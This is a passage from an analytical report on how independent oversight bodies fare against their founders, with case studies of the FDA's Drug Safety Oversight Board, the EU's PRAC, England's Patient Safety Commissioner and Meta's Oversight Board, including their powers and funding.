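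The courts have not settled this. In March 2024 a federal appeals court refused to pause the FTC's proceeding while Meta pursued five separate constitutional objections, and Mehrotra (2024) quotes the court's view that none was likely to succeed. The FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* (2024) then rejected Meta's objections to the agency's authority. But in May 2025 the appeals court revived Meta's challenge over the settlement and sent it back to the lower court, as Bloomberg Law's *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision* (2025) reported. In April 2026 the government opposed Meta's renewed request to stop the proceeding, arguing that Meta had settled knowing that the law let the FTC modify its own orders, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026). In the latest reported step, Meta's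 lawyer repeated the argument about jurisdiction to a federal judge in Washington, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

More than three years after the FTC made its allegations, the original order remains in force and the FTC has not managed to tighten it. The committee's ratings have not changed either. The dispute is about new restrictions, and Meta has not tried to abolish the committee, which is some evidence that the protection works, although an obedient committee would also survive.

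Bodies other than the FTC can also punish Meta for broken privacy promises. Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial* reported that in 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered the company to pay $25 billion for false statements about its data practices, some of them made after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. That is five times the 2019 penalty. The order punishes Meta for what it told the public but gives the committee no new power.

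### When a threat works

The Dunlop Committee and Facebook's committee are too different to show whether a credible threat of law matters more than formal powers. Companies followed the Dunlop Committee's advice even though it had no legal powers, while the FTC still found fault with Facebook even though its committee had a court order. But that order gave the committee no power over products, so its record can't show that such a power would have failed. The two bodies also asked for different things. A new warning on a label costs a drug maker much less than limits on the use of data would cost a company that earns its money from advertising.

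A simple model helps to separate the parts of a threat. Suppose a company expects a penalty with probability p if it defies a body, and with probability q even if it obeys. The penalty would cost it L, and obeying costs C. The threat gives the company a reason to obey if

(p − q) × L > C

Exclusion from federal health programmes would be an enormous loss for a large drug company, but the chance of it happening is close to zero. With invented numbers, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $10 billion is an expected loss of $10 million, which would not by itself justify a compliance programme that costs $50 million. The chance is much higher for a small dental chain, since its patients can go elsewhere. Whether the enforcer has ever imposed the penalty on a company of similar size and importance is therefore a better guide to its force than how large the penalty is.

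The Dunlop Committee raises a different problem because q was high. The government was preparing a law anyway, so companies could not avoid one by behaving well. They could only hope to delay or soften it, so L was only the difference between a later or milder law and a harsh one passed quickly. Either the requests must have been easy enough to meet that this difference was sufficient reason to comply, or companies must have complied largely for the other reasons.

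The main objection to relying on threats of legislation is that if companies cooperate with a voluntary body because they hope to postpone a law, the body's success may well postpone it. In 1963 two members of the group that proposed the Dunlop Committee formally dissented over a related worry. They doubted that voluntary cooperation would be enough and wanted a thorough overhaul of drug law. The government disagreed, saying that legislation on so large a subject was bound to take time and that action on safety should not wait for it.

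Britain did not start compulsory licensing until almost ten years after thalidomide was withdrawn. The US Congress tightened its drug law in October 1962, within a year of the withdrawal, although it was amending an existing system and Britain had to build one. *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos* describes how the Medicines Act applied only to new drugs, leaving thousands of older ones in use without further review. Each year of delay added more drugs whose makers had never been legally required to prove that they worked. A committee set up in 1975 to assess the old drugs did not finish until 1990.

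It is harder to show that the voluntary committee caused the delay. A new government took office in 1964 and ordered its own inquiry into the drug industry. The inquiry did not report until September 1967, and the Act followed about a year later. Without the Dunlop Committee, ministers might have moved faster, or they might have left the public with no check at all for most of the 1960s. On balance the committee was probably worth having, but the good reputation of a voluntary scheme can be used to argue against regulation long afterwards. More than a decade after the Act took effect, Hartley and Maynard (1982) discussed a possible return to voluntary approval. Their publisher, the Office of Health Economics, which the drug industry had founded, added that the Dunlop scheme had "operated effectively".

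A threat of legislation is more convincing, and less likely to become an excuse for delay, if the government has published a bill or set a date. Drug makers faced such a threat together, and their associations could hold members to a promise. A single company's safety council has no such support, and the company that created it may think its own conduct will hardly change the odds of an industry-wide law. A threat aimed at that company is more useful to the council, especially if it names the body the company must keep, as the FTC's order does and as OpenAI's agreement with two attorneys general does for its safety committee.

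Even then, somebody has to want to enforce it, and regulators change their minds. After X Corp, formerly Twitter, misused people's data, a 2022 FTC order required it to report regularly to the agency. In May 2026 the company petitioned the FTC to set aside or modify the order. *X's FTC Petition to Waive Privacy Violation Order Should be Rejected* (Budington, 2026) urged the agency to refuse. If a company can persuade the regulator to release it, an order meant to last for decades may end when new commissioners take over.

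## Reading what the body may decide: drug safety boards after Vioxx and Mediator

An outside enforcer can hold a founder only to what the founding document contains, which is often less than the announcement suggested. The opening statement of purpose is usually broad. The clauses on voting and on what happens to the body's conclusions matter more, and they tend to come much later. Drug regulation is a good place to practise reading founding documents, because they are public and some of the bodies have existed long enough for readers to compare the text with what followed.

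### The board the FDA created after Vioxx

In September 2004 the drug company Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx because of possible risks to the heart. Merck's own trial had earlier found more heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx than among those taking the painkiller naproxen. At a congressional hearing that November, critics accused the FDA of being too slow to act on evidence it had obtained in 2001.

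The government announced the DSB the following February. California Healthline's *HHS Announces Creation of Board To Monitor Drug Safety Information at FDA* reported the first reactions. Mike Leavitt, the health secretary, promised "openness and enhanced independence". But the board could only advise, with no authority to take a drug off the market or change how a company sold it. Sidney Wolfe of the consumer group Public Citizen called it "a cruel hoax". Senator Chuck Grassley, a prominent critic of the FDA, welcomed another check on the agency but wanted its drug safety office to become truly independent. Bruce Psaty, a professor at the University of Washington, thought the board was a good first step but said the FDA itself lacked the authority to do some basic things.

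The board's membership made the promise of independence harder to believe. Officials of the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research, which approves drugs for the FDA, held 14 of the 18 seats and 11 of the 15 votes, according to FDAnews' *Drug Safety Oversight Board Consists of Mostly CDER Officials* (2005). The center's acting director, Steven Galson, answered that members directly involved in a decision about a drug could not vote on it, with no exceptions, as FDAnews' *DSB Members Will Be Held to Strict Conflict-of-Interest Rules, FDA Says* reported. That rule still lets the center's officials judge decisions made by close colleagues or by the director they all work for.

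The closest thing the board had to a charter was a chapter in the center's policy manual, the FDA's *Drug Safety Oversight Board (DSB)* (2005). The opening of the version revised in March 2007 tells the board to oversee how the center manages important safety issues and to adjudicate disputes between its offices. Several pages later, the manual states that the board's decisions "will serve as recommendations to the Center Director", who keeps final authority, so the board lacks the power to decide that "adjudicate" suggests. An office director who disagrees with a recommendation can appeal to the center director before the decision, and nothing obliges the center director to explain a refusal.

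The voting rules weakened the board further. By 2007 it had 17 voting members, 13 of them from the center. A recommendation needed a two-thirds majority, which is 12 votes if everyone attends, so the center's officials could pass one without the support of any of the four outsiders. If the vote was closer than two-thirds, the board sent no recommendation, although the director was supposed to take the discussion into account. The board was therefore least likely to make a recommendation on the questions that divided it most, where a second opinion would be most useful.

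The February announcement had also promised seats for the chairs of outside committees, but the manual mentions these chairs only as consultants whom the board "may engage".

At its founding, the DSB scores 0 on all three scales because the director did not have to answer it publicly, it had no money of its own, and the FDA could have closed it without anyone else's approval.

### Which office held the power

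The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, investigated how the FDA handled the safety of drugs already on the market. Between December 2004 and March 2006, its staff interviewed FDA managers and scientists, former officials and outside experts, studied internal policies, and reconstructed the history of four drugs with serious safety problems. They did not assess whether the FDA's scientific conclusions were correct, and four cases can't show how often the process went wrong. But it was fairly easy to determine from documents and interviews who made the decisions.

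GAO's *Drug Safety* (2006) found that the Office of New Drugs, which approves drugs, also decided what to do when an approved drug turned out to be dangerous. The Office of Drug Safety served mainly as its consultant. The new-drugs office had 715 staff and spent $110.6 million in 2005, while the safety office had 106 staff and spent $26.9 million. The safety office and its predecessors had had eight directors in ten years. Its staff complained that their reports sometimes fell into a "black hole". The office couldn't tell GAO which safety actions its staff had recommended in 2004 because it hadn't tracked them.

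One of the four drugs was Bextra, the painkiller that later figured in Pfizer's fraud settlement. In March 2004 the safety staff recommended a boxed warning, the most serious kind on a prescription drug's label. They had found a risk of serious skin reactions 8 to 13 times higher than with similar drugs. The new-drugs division in charge of Bextra did not agree at first. It asked for another analysis and accepted the warning about five months later. In 2005 the FDA asked Pfizer to withdraw the drug, partly because of the same risk.

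Arava, a treatment for rheumatoid arthritis, is a less clear case. In 2002 safety staff concluded that it could cause fatal liver failure and recommended withdrawing it. The new-drugs office and the safety office's own director disagreed. A panel of senior staff reviewed 16 cases of liver failure, and most of its members thought Arava was the likely cause in only two. When an outside advisory committee met in 2003, the new-drugs office presented its analysis but did not let the safety staff present theirs. The committee voted unanimously that the drug's benefits outweighed its risks.

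The safety staff may well have been wrong about Arava. But they did not present their case to the committee that was supposed to give independent advice, because the office they disagreed with set the committee's agenda. Similarly, in February 2004 the new-drugs office stopped an epidemiologist from presenting his analysis linking antidepressants to suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children. The directors of the center and of the new-drugs office later told GAO that this was a mistake.

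The manual assigned disputes of this sort to the DSB, but as of February 2006, some eight months after its first meeting, the board had not handled a formal one. GAO thought the board might help with important, high-level decisions, but doubted its neutrality because managers who oversaw drug approvals sat on it and its recommendations went to a director responsible for both approvals and safety.

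The FDA rejected GAO's description of its safety office as a consultant, saying the two offices were equal partners. GAO kept the description, noting that both offices called the safety office's reports "consults". The politicians who had asked for the investigation also interpreted its findings differently. In the Los Angeles Times' *Drug Safety Still Seen as Lagging*, Representative Joe Barton concluded that the system might need "some fine-tuning", while Grassley called its problems "systemic and cultural".

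Three years later, for *Drug Safety* (2009), GAO held small group discussions with 52 employees of the two offices and had each of them fill in a questionnaire. It chose people without management duties who had worked at the center for at least four years, so most could compare the situation before and after 2006. The sample is too small to represent everyone in either office. Of the 52 employees, 39 thought the safety office had gained influence since 2006. Among the new-drugs staff, 14 of 22 considered the safety office an equal partner, but 17 of the 30 safety staff said the new-drugs office still had more influence.

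The formal division of authority supports the safety staff's view. The two offices had signed an agreement in 2008 to contribute equally, but the new-drugs office kept the final say on most regulatory actions. The safety office had taken over only one type of decision, the approval of brand names for new drugs. The FDA intended to transfer two more but had set no date. GAO recommended a plan with a timetable, and in 2012 the FDA replied that events had made this unnecessary. GAO recorded the recommendation as not implemented.

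By 2009 the DSB played only a marginal part in this argument. The FDA described it to GAO as a forum for discussing emerging and often controversial safety issues. Thirteen of the 52 employees said they had disagreed with the FDA about something that could seriously harm public health, but none had used the center's separate procedure for individual disputes. Some preferred to put their view in writing, some didn't know the procedure existed, and three doubted its fairness.

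### What Congress gave the agency, and what it gave the board

Congress acted most fully on Psaty's complaint about authority. Before 2007 the FDA could withdraw its approval of a drug, but it rarely did. It had to negotiate most lesser measures, including new warnings on labels, with the company. It could require a safety study of a marketed drug only in limited circumstances, and otherwise had to ask. Companies often agreed to do these studies and then didn't finish them. GAO cited one estimate that companies completed 24 percent of such studies between 1991 and 2003.

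The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 gave the FDA the power to require a company to study a serious risk after a drug is on sale. It also lets the FDA direct the company to change the drug's label and require a risk management plan, which may include conditions on how doctors and pharmacies supply the drug. Companies that violate these requirements face fines.

The center's spending on the safety of marketed drugs also rose, from about $54 million in 2006 to $139 million in 2008, including $55 million from fees that drug companies pay. The safety office's own budget grew from about $31 million to $71 million over the same period.

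The board got much less. It still only provides oversight and advice, but the Act wrote it into law, so the FDA can no longer abolish it without Congress. The current text, published on govinfo, requires the board to "meet at least monthly" and restricts membership to federal employees, which rules out the outside chairs.

The board's one new function is to review disputes over risk management plans. If a company and the FDA can't agree on the contents of a plan for a drug already on the market, the company can ask the board for a review, but it can't use this route to contest whether the drug needs a plan at all. The board hears both sides and has five days after the meeting to make a written recommendation. The government must publish the recommendation within another five days and then issue a decision. The board scores 1 on decision rights for these disputes because the government must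 answer publicly but can reject the recommendation. In 2005 the FDA had said that companies could not even address the board unless it invited them. Two years later, companies had a legal right to a hearing, but the safety staff whose warnings had gone unheeded gained no comparable right.

A crisis can therefore strengthen an institution a great deal while leaving its new board weak, so it is useful to forecast the two separately. Wolfe was largely right about the board, but its weakness did not mean that Vioxx would change nothing. Legislators who want quick results have good reason to give new powers to an agency that already has inspectors, lawyers and a budget. A board of officials who meet once a month could not easily run a programme of required studies.

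A more critical reading is that the board helped the FDA avoid a bigger change. Grassley had co-written a bill to turn the safety office into an independent center within the agency. That bill had stalled by 2006, and the new-drugs office kept its final say after the 2007 Act. The board may have made an independent center seem less urgent. But Barton, who chaired the House committee in charge of drug policy, saw no crisis, so the bill might have failed even without the board.

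### Whether the board still meets

In December 2020, the FDA's web page about its *Drug Safety Oversight Board* still described monthly meetings. By April 2024 the FDA had changed the wording to "on an ad-hoc basis", and the version online in August 2026 gives no frequency.

The FDA's Drug Safety Oversight Board, which the law requires to meet every month, went 23 months between meetings. *Drug Safety Oversight Board (DSB) Meeting June 26, 2024* (2024) lists the safety warnings issued since the previous meeting, on July 25, 2022. In July 2026, the FDA's list of meeting summaries, *Drug Safety Oversight Board Meetings*, had none for 2025 or 2026.

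The board still exists in law. The FDA's *Drug Safety Oversight Board (DSB) Roster* (2026), dated January 15, names the center's deputy director as chair and lists representatives from other federal agencies, with five places vacant. There is no public sign of a meeting in the past two years, though the board may have met since 2024 without the FDA posting a summary.

The DSB's original work seems to have gone elsewhere. In January 2020 the center launched a separate Drug Risk Management Board to analyse and resolve major safety issues quickly (Brennan, 2020, *CDER to Launch Drug Risk Management Board*). Under the center's procedure for new safety signals (FDA, 2020, *Collaborative Identification, Evaluation, and Resolution of a Newly Identified Safety Signal (NISS)*), disagreements within a review team go to existing management bodies, including this new board. The procedure mentions a DSB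 meeting as one of several reasons for extending a deadline. Peters and Hogwood would probably call this succession, except that the old body never closed. The center can simply leave it idle, whereas closing it would take an act of Congress.

On the law alone, the DSB would score 2 for continuity, but its latest score is 1 because the FDA has disregarded the monthly meetings the law requires. The board still scores 0 for budget and, except in disputes over risk management plans, 0 for decision rights. Nobody appears to have penalised the FDA for the missed meetings, and it is hard to see who would. No drug approval, warning or withdrawal depends on the board having met, so no company or patient suffers a loss they could easily sue over.

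### PRAC and the Mediator scandal

The European committee also makes recommendations rather than decisions, but other regulators can't simply leave them unanswered.

PRAC's history is linked to Mediator, a drug that the French company Servier sold from 1976 for people with diabetes and that French doctors widely prescribed for weight loss. It damaged heart valves. Irène Frachon, a lung specialist in Brest, gathered cases and pressed the French regulator to act. The drug left the French market in November 2009, years after it had disappeared from Spain and Italy. Estimates of deaths in France range from about 500 to 2,000. In 2021 a Paris court convicted Servier of aggravated deception and manslaughter, and fined the French regulator for acting too late.

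The Mediator scandal reinforced a reform that was already under way, so PRAC is only partly a reactive safety body. The European Commission proposed the committee in December 2008, almost a year before the drug's withdrawal. The EU adopted the law in December 2010, just as the scandal was becoming a national affair in France, and PRAC began work in July 2012. The scandal clearly led to a second round of legislation in October 2012, which strengthened the rules for triggering an EU-wide safety review and obliged companies to tell regulators why they were withdrawing a drug.

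Its founding document, Regulation 1235/2010, differs from the DSB's on almost every clause that matters.

| Clause | DSB | PRAC |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Federal employees. In 2007 the center that approves drugs had 13 of 17 votes. | One member from each EU country, six independent experts, one representative of patients and one of health professionals. |
| Who receives a recommendation | The director of that center. | The European Medicines Agency's main committee on human medicines, or a coordination group of national regulators. |
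| If the recipient disagrees | The director decides. The manual requires no explanation. | The recipient must attach a detailed scientific explanation of the differences. |
| Who makes the result binding | The FDA. | The European Commission, or the national regulators themselves if they all agree. |

Most of PRAC's members come from national regulators that also approve drugs, so it is not completely separate from the people who approve them, but no single approving office controls it. It also has a fixed place in EU-wide safety reviews, where it assesses the evidence first and the other bodies start from its recommendation. If regulators skipped a step that the law requires, a company could challenge the decision in the EU's courts. Unlike the DSB, PRAC therefore has outsiders with a reason to complain if it stops meeting.

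Valproate shows how the steps work. It is an effective epilepsy drug that also treats bipolar disorder, but about one in ten babies exposed to it in the womb has a physical malformation, and three or four in ten have developmental problems. In 2014 PRAC recommended that doctors not prescribe it to women and girls who could become pregnant unless other treatments had failed. The coordination group endorsed the recommendation, and countries changed the drug's labels and sent out warnings.

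In 2017 the French regulator asked for a new review of valproate because it was concerned that the measures weren't working well enough. PRAC held its first public hearing that September, where patients and families said they had never received the warnings. In February 2018 it recommended that women who could become pregnant take valproate only under a formal pregnancy prevention programme. The coordination group endorsed the new measures in March, and in May the Commission made them legally binding across the EU.

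The second review counts both for and against PRAC. The committee had the authority to reopen its own earlier advice and replace it with something stricter, but regulators had already followed that advice for more than two years while women kept taking the drug without knowing the risk. This is the means–ends gap that Bromley and Powell described. A label change can fully bind the company and still have little effect on what a doctor tells a patient.

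Other authorities can also hold PRAC back. In January 2018 it recommended suspending hydroxyethyl starch, a fluid given to hospital patients who had lost blood, because doctors were still using it in critically ill patients whom it could harm. The Commission asked PRAC to consider further whether patients needed the product, which stayed on the market under tighter controls. After a later study showed that hospitals were still not following the restrictions, PRAC recommended suspension again, and the Commission agreed in 2022. PRAC could not stop sales on its own, and it took four years and new data to get the suspension it had recommended.

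PRAC gets a 1 on decision rights because the bodies that receive its recommendations can depart from them if they justify doing so. That is only one level above the DSB, but the practical difference is much larger because regulators normally follow PRAC. It gets a 2 on budget. Drug companies have paid EU fees for safety reviews since 2014, under a law the agency can't change by itself, but the money goes to the agency and national regulators rather than to the committee. PRAC gets a 3 on continuity because of the courts.

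The current reform of EU drug law leaves PRAC in a strong position. The Commission's April 2023 proposal would keep it as one of two main committees for human medicines. The proposal would remove three of the agency's other scientific committees, including those for children's medicines and rare diseases, and move their expertise into working groups.

### England's Patient Safety Commissioner

Valproate also led to a very different kind of office. In July 2020 a government-commissioned review chaired by Julia Cumberlege, a member of the House of Lords, published *First Do No Harm*, which examined valproate, the hormonal pregnancy test Primodos and the surgical mesh that many women received for incontinence or prolapse. In all three cases, patients had reported harm for years without a proper response. The review recommended a commissioner who would speak for patients, work outside the health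 system and answer to Parliament.

The Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021 created the post, and Henrietta Hughes, a family doctor, took it up in September 2022. The office has a firmer legal basis than the DSB had at the start, but the Act departs from the review on independence. The health secretary appoints the commissioner, and the health department funds the office and sets its budget. The commissioner can ask for information, publish reports and make recommendations about medicines and medical devices. She can't order a hospital or company to change anything, take a product off the market or award compensation. Her decision rights rate no higher than 1, because even an organisation that answers her can refuse to act. Budget rates 1. Continuity rates 2, because ministers need Parliament to abolish the post.

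The commissioner's most prominent work shows the effect of these limits. Ministers asked Hughes to consider how the state might compensate people harmed by valproate and mesh. Her February 2024 report recommended initial payments of £100,000 to each person harmed by valproate and £20,000 to each woman harmed by mesh, with later payments based on need. A year later the government, which had requested the work and would have to pay, had still not committed to a scheme. The commissioner could criticise the delay in public but had no means of ending it.

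In July 2025 a review of patient safety organisations by Penny Dash, a doctor and senior health service official, recommended moving the office into Britain's drug and device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. The argument is that England has too many bodies giving hospitals overlapping advice, and that a small office could have more influence closer to decision-makers. The GAO's findings on the FDA's safety office give reason to doubt this, because that office was also inside the regulator and still struggled to be heard. The commissioner would also join an agency that *First Do No Harm* had told to overhaul how it collects and acts on patients' reports of harm.

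## Checking who pays: Meta's Oversight Board

The department that England's Patient Safety Commissioner criticises also sets her budget. Meta tried to avoid that problem by putting its Oversight Board's money into a trust and giving up the right to take it back. This has protected the Board's rulings fairly well, but the money runs out every few years, and so far only Meta has added more.

### From the scandals to the first rulings

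The Board was a response to several crises. Russian operatives had used Facebook to influence the 2016 US election. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, which also led to Facebook's privacy committee, broke in 2018. That same year, UN investigators found that the platform had helped spread hatred of the Rohingya minority in Myanmar. According to the Oversight Board's December 2025 review, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, many users also complained that Facebook was removing legitimate political speech, art and satire under rules that seemed vague and arbitrary.

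Mark Zuckerberg announced the plan for the Board in November 2018. Facebook published the charter in September 2019 and committed $130 million before the end of that year. The first members took their seats in May 2020, and in January 2021 the Board overturned Facebook in four of its first five rulings. A founder could have lost interest in the more than two years between the announcement and those rulings, but Facebook had already committed the money.

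### The charter, the trust and the members

Meta, a majority of the Oversight Board and a majority of the trustees who manage the Board's money must all agree to any change to the Board's charter. The trustees may use that money only to fund, manage and oversee the Board. A separate company under the trust employs the Board's staff.

Facebook had the most influence over membership at the start, when it appointed the first trustees and chose four co-chairs. The co-chairs and the company then picked the other early members together. Since then, the Board has selected its own candidates and the trustees have appointed them, for up to three three-year terms. Meta says it can't fire members, and that its employees and their spouses can't join. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for a ruling. Under the charter, the Board was expected to have about 40 members,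 but it had only 20 in July 2026 (Oversight Board, 2026).

The Oversight Board (2025) announced in its annual report for 2024 that its co-chairs have joined the managers of the company that runs the Board, so the same group now handles strategy, budget and operations. This may well be more efficient, but it also means that the people who lead the rulings now help plan a budget that they know Meta has to renew.

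### From an appeal to a ruling

The Oversight Board's *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world* (2024) describes the main stages of a case, and the charter and bylaws give the remaining details.

1. A user who disagrees with Meta about a post on Facebook, Instagram or Threads first goes through Meta's own appeals process. After that, the user can appeal to the Board. Meta can also refer a case itself.
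2. A committee of members selects a few cases, mostly ones that matter beyond the single post.
3. A panel of five members compares Meta's decision with the company's policies, values and human rights commitments. The panel invites public comments and puts questions to Meta.
4. The whole Board reviews the draft, and a majority can send the case to a new panel.
5. The Board publishes its ruling. Meta has seven days to carry it out, unless doing so could break the law.

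The Board usually adds recommendations on policy, and Meta has 60 days to answer those in public. It may say no.

A case from Cambodia shows the difference between the Board's orders and its recommendations. In 2023 the Board ordered Meta to take down a Facebook video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence. It also recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts.

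Meta had an obvious reason to agree to this split, because it gave up control where it had little to lose. A ruling on one post, even a wrong one, has almost no effect on the company. A change of policy applies to billions of posts, and it can require new software, more moderators or a quarrel with a government. There is also a respectable argument for the split, which is that a part-time panel with a handful of cases knows too little about the side effects of a new rule to impose it.

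For decision rights, the Board scores 3 on individual posts, because Meta can override a ruling only under the legal exception, and 1 on policy. Both scores are the same in December 2026 as they were at the founding, because Meta has kept carrying out the rulings and answering the recommendations.

### What Meta has paid

Meta made a second grant of $150 million in July 2022. The Oversight Board said at the time that the trust's terms made both grants irrevocable. Axios' *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board* (2022) described the new money as a three-year commitment, which averages $50 million a year.

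The size of the next commitment is less clear. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* puts it at $30 million or more a year for three years from 2024, a figure from Reuters. But Stephen Neal, the trust's chair, described a $30 million contribution that would keep the Board running through 2027. Both accounts could be right if the $30 million was a first instalment. Neal also mentioned "targeted budget cuts" at the Board.

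In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* cited unnamed sources who said that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly that year, had signalled more cuts for 2027 and 2028, and might stop paying after that. Staff were expecting another round of layoffs. Soon afterwards, Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet* cited a source who said that Meta had provided only half of the money for 2028. A Meta spokesperson pointed to the company's existing commitment through 2028 and said that "nothing has changed".

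Then, in May, the Board's co-chair Paolo Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that new money had secured the Board's work through 2028. Carozza did not give the amount, but Reuters put it at $13 million, according to heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars*.

| Date | Money | Period | Confirmed or reported |
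|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $130 million | First years of the Board | Confirmed by the Board |
| July 2022 | $150 million | Three years | Amount confirmed by the Board, period reported by Axios |
| 2024 | $30 million, or at least $30 million a year for three years | Through 2027 | First figure confirmed by the trust's chair, second reported by Reuters |
| April 2026 | A significant cut in 2026, with more signalled | 2026 to 2028 | Reported by Platformer from unnamed sources |
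| April 2026 | Half of the 2028 money still unpaid | 2028 | Reported by Engadget from an unnamed source |
| May 2026 | $13 million | Through 2028 | Extension confirmed by the Board, amount reported by Reuters |
| After 2028 | No known commitment, and Meta may stop paying | From 2029 | Possible end of funding reported by Platformer |

If the $13 million has to pay for all of 2028, it is less than half the yearly sum Reuters reported for the years before, and about a quarter of the yearly sum from 2022. Savings in the trust may cover some of the difference. Meta could afford more. Its 2024 revenue was about $164 billion, so on average it took in $30 million in less than two hours.

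A founder can't take back money it has put in an irrevocable trust, but it can refuse to add more after a ruling it dislikes. The trust therefore protects the body only for as long as the existing money lasts. If a trust holds $40 million (an invented figure) and the body spends $20 million a year, the money lasts two years. The body could make it last four years by halving its spending, but it would then do less work, so the founder can shrink the body just by withholding the next grant.

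At its founding, the Board scores 3 for budget because Meta couldn't withdraw the money it had given. Its latest budget score is 2 because funding for the later years depends on payments that Meta can reduce or let lapse. Continuity falls from 2 to 1 because Meta can stop paying without anyone's consent, even though formally ending the arrangement requires the consent of the trustees and the Board.

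If the Board softened its criticism to please Meta, that criticism would probably be mildest when the Board needed money. Its published work doesn't clearly show this. Around the time of the talks in spring 2026, it was pressing Meta to invest in better tools for detecting AI-generated content. In October 2026, five months after the top-up, it published a statement by its co-chairs on Meta's handling of elections (Oversight Board, 2026). *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (IANS, 2026) reports that Meta had wrongly removed an Instagram account of the US protest movement No Kings and had restricted advertising accounts linked to Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, during his election campaign. The co-chairs said that Meta's safeguards should have caught the first error and that specialists should have reviewed the second case.

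That published criticism is reassuring, but it is incomplete evidence because outsiders can't see which cases the Board chose not to take. Platformer's sources also said that Meta had been referring fewer cases and policy questions. A funder can make a body less relevant in this way without any disagreement over money.

### The price of a ruling

Engadget reported that by April 2026 Meta had paid more than $280 million and the Board had made more than 200 decisions on individual posts, which works out to about $1.4 million per decision. This estimate is rough. It may be too high because the trust had not spent all of the money, or too low because $280 million is exactly the sum of the first two grants and may leave out later ones.

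A single year gives a better estimate of the current cost per decision. The Board issued 65 decisions in 2024. If it spent between $30 million and $50 million that year, a range inferred from Meta's grants, each decision cost between $460,000 and $770,000 on average. But 31 of the 65 were summary decisions, short accounts of cases where Meta reversed itself after the Board had asked about the post. If all the spending is divided among the other 34, the average is between $0.9 million and $1.5 million.

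The Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024, a third more than in 2023. It issued about one decision for every 8,600 appeals, or 0.012 percent. The share was even lower at first, with 25 rulings from more than a million appeals by July 2022. Working faster would not let the Board rule on every appeal, though critics often call it slow and rulings can take months. At $460,000 each, ruling on every appeal from 2024 would have cost more than $250 billion, which is more than Meta's entire revenue.

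The Board makes much more sense as a way to find faults in Meta's rules by studying a few cases closely than as a court of appeal for ordinary users. Most of its value therefore has to come from its recommendations, of which it made 48 in 2024.

The trust has also paid for Appeals Centre Europe, which covers several platforms and is closer to an ordinary complaints service. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, over half of them eligible for review. The centre's decisions are not binding, but the platforms have to engage with it in good faith.

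### How many recommendations Meta has carried out

The Oversight Board's own table, which shows the status of 317 recommendations in August 2025, gives a less favorable picture than the usual claim that Meta has implemented about 75 percent of more than 300 recommendations. The Board's five-year review makes that claim in almost the same words.

| Status | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out, with published proof | 60 | 19% |
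| Partly carried out, with published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it has done this or already did it, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Declined after a feasibility study | 12 | 4% |
| Declined | 34 | 11% |
| Left out or reframed by Meta | 26 | 8% |

(The numbers add up to 315, and the table doesn't account for the other two.)

The total reaches roughly three quarters only if the first four rows are counted together. Published information proves full implementation for about one recommendation in five, and full or partial implementation for about one in three. Those two groups grew by 32 recommendations over the previous year, while the group that Meta had left out or reframed grew by ten.

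The Board and Meta separately track Meta's responses to the Board's recommendations. The Board's data team uses its own method and asks Meta for proof. Meta publishes its own report twice a year, and *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) states that Meta had answered 326 recommendations by the end of 2025. Both organisations benefit from a high success rate, and the Board could raise it by making easier requests. The Dunlop Committee's perfect record had the same weakness.

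Some of the harder requests failed. In a case about American posts on abortion, the Board recommended that Meta regularly publish the data it uses to measure how accurately it enforces its rules on violence. Meta has not published this data, which would have let outsiders judge whether the errors in the case were isolated.

Independent researchers can check whether Meta has changed its published rules, but they mostly can't see how it enforces them. The Board has begun to publish evidence of its effects on users, which Douek had found missing. It had criticised Meta for almost automatically removing the Arabic word "shaheed" (loosely, "martyr") when it appeared with the name of someone Meta had listed as dangerous. After Meta relaxed the rule, the Board's data team looked at posts with over 50,000 views and found that the daily number containing the word had risen by 19.5 percent.

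This is better evidence than a count of promises, but it only compares March to August 2024 with October 2024 to April 2025. Israel killed the Hezbollah leader Hassan Nasrallah in late September 2024 and was at war in Lebanon that autumn, so people would probably have used the word more often even under the old rule. Comparing the word with similar words that Meta had never restricted would help separate the effect of the rule change from that of the conflict.

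The most useful outside study resulted from the Board's 2021 recommendation for an independent review of whether Facebook moderated posts about Israel and Palestine fairly. Meta commissioned the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility, which found that moderation during the fighting in May 2021 appeared to have harmed Palestinian users' freedom of expression. Poor language skills were a large part of the problem and had also let some antisemitic posts stay up. Meta promised more moderators who could read the relevant dialects and introduced software to detect hate speech in Hebrew.

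### The changes of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced the largest change to its content policy since it created the Board. The company ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hate speech, including protections for immigrants and LGBTQ people. It also said it would stop looking for many kinds of violation unless a user reported them. According to Engadget, Zuckerberg reportedly drove the changes after meeting Donald Trump, then president-elect, and Meta did not consult the Board.

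The Oversight Board at first welcomed the news that Meta would revise its approach to fact-checking. It then added a note that Meta had announced further changes that morning and that the Board would review them. Apparently the Board had not known the full plan when it wrote its first response.

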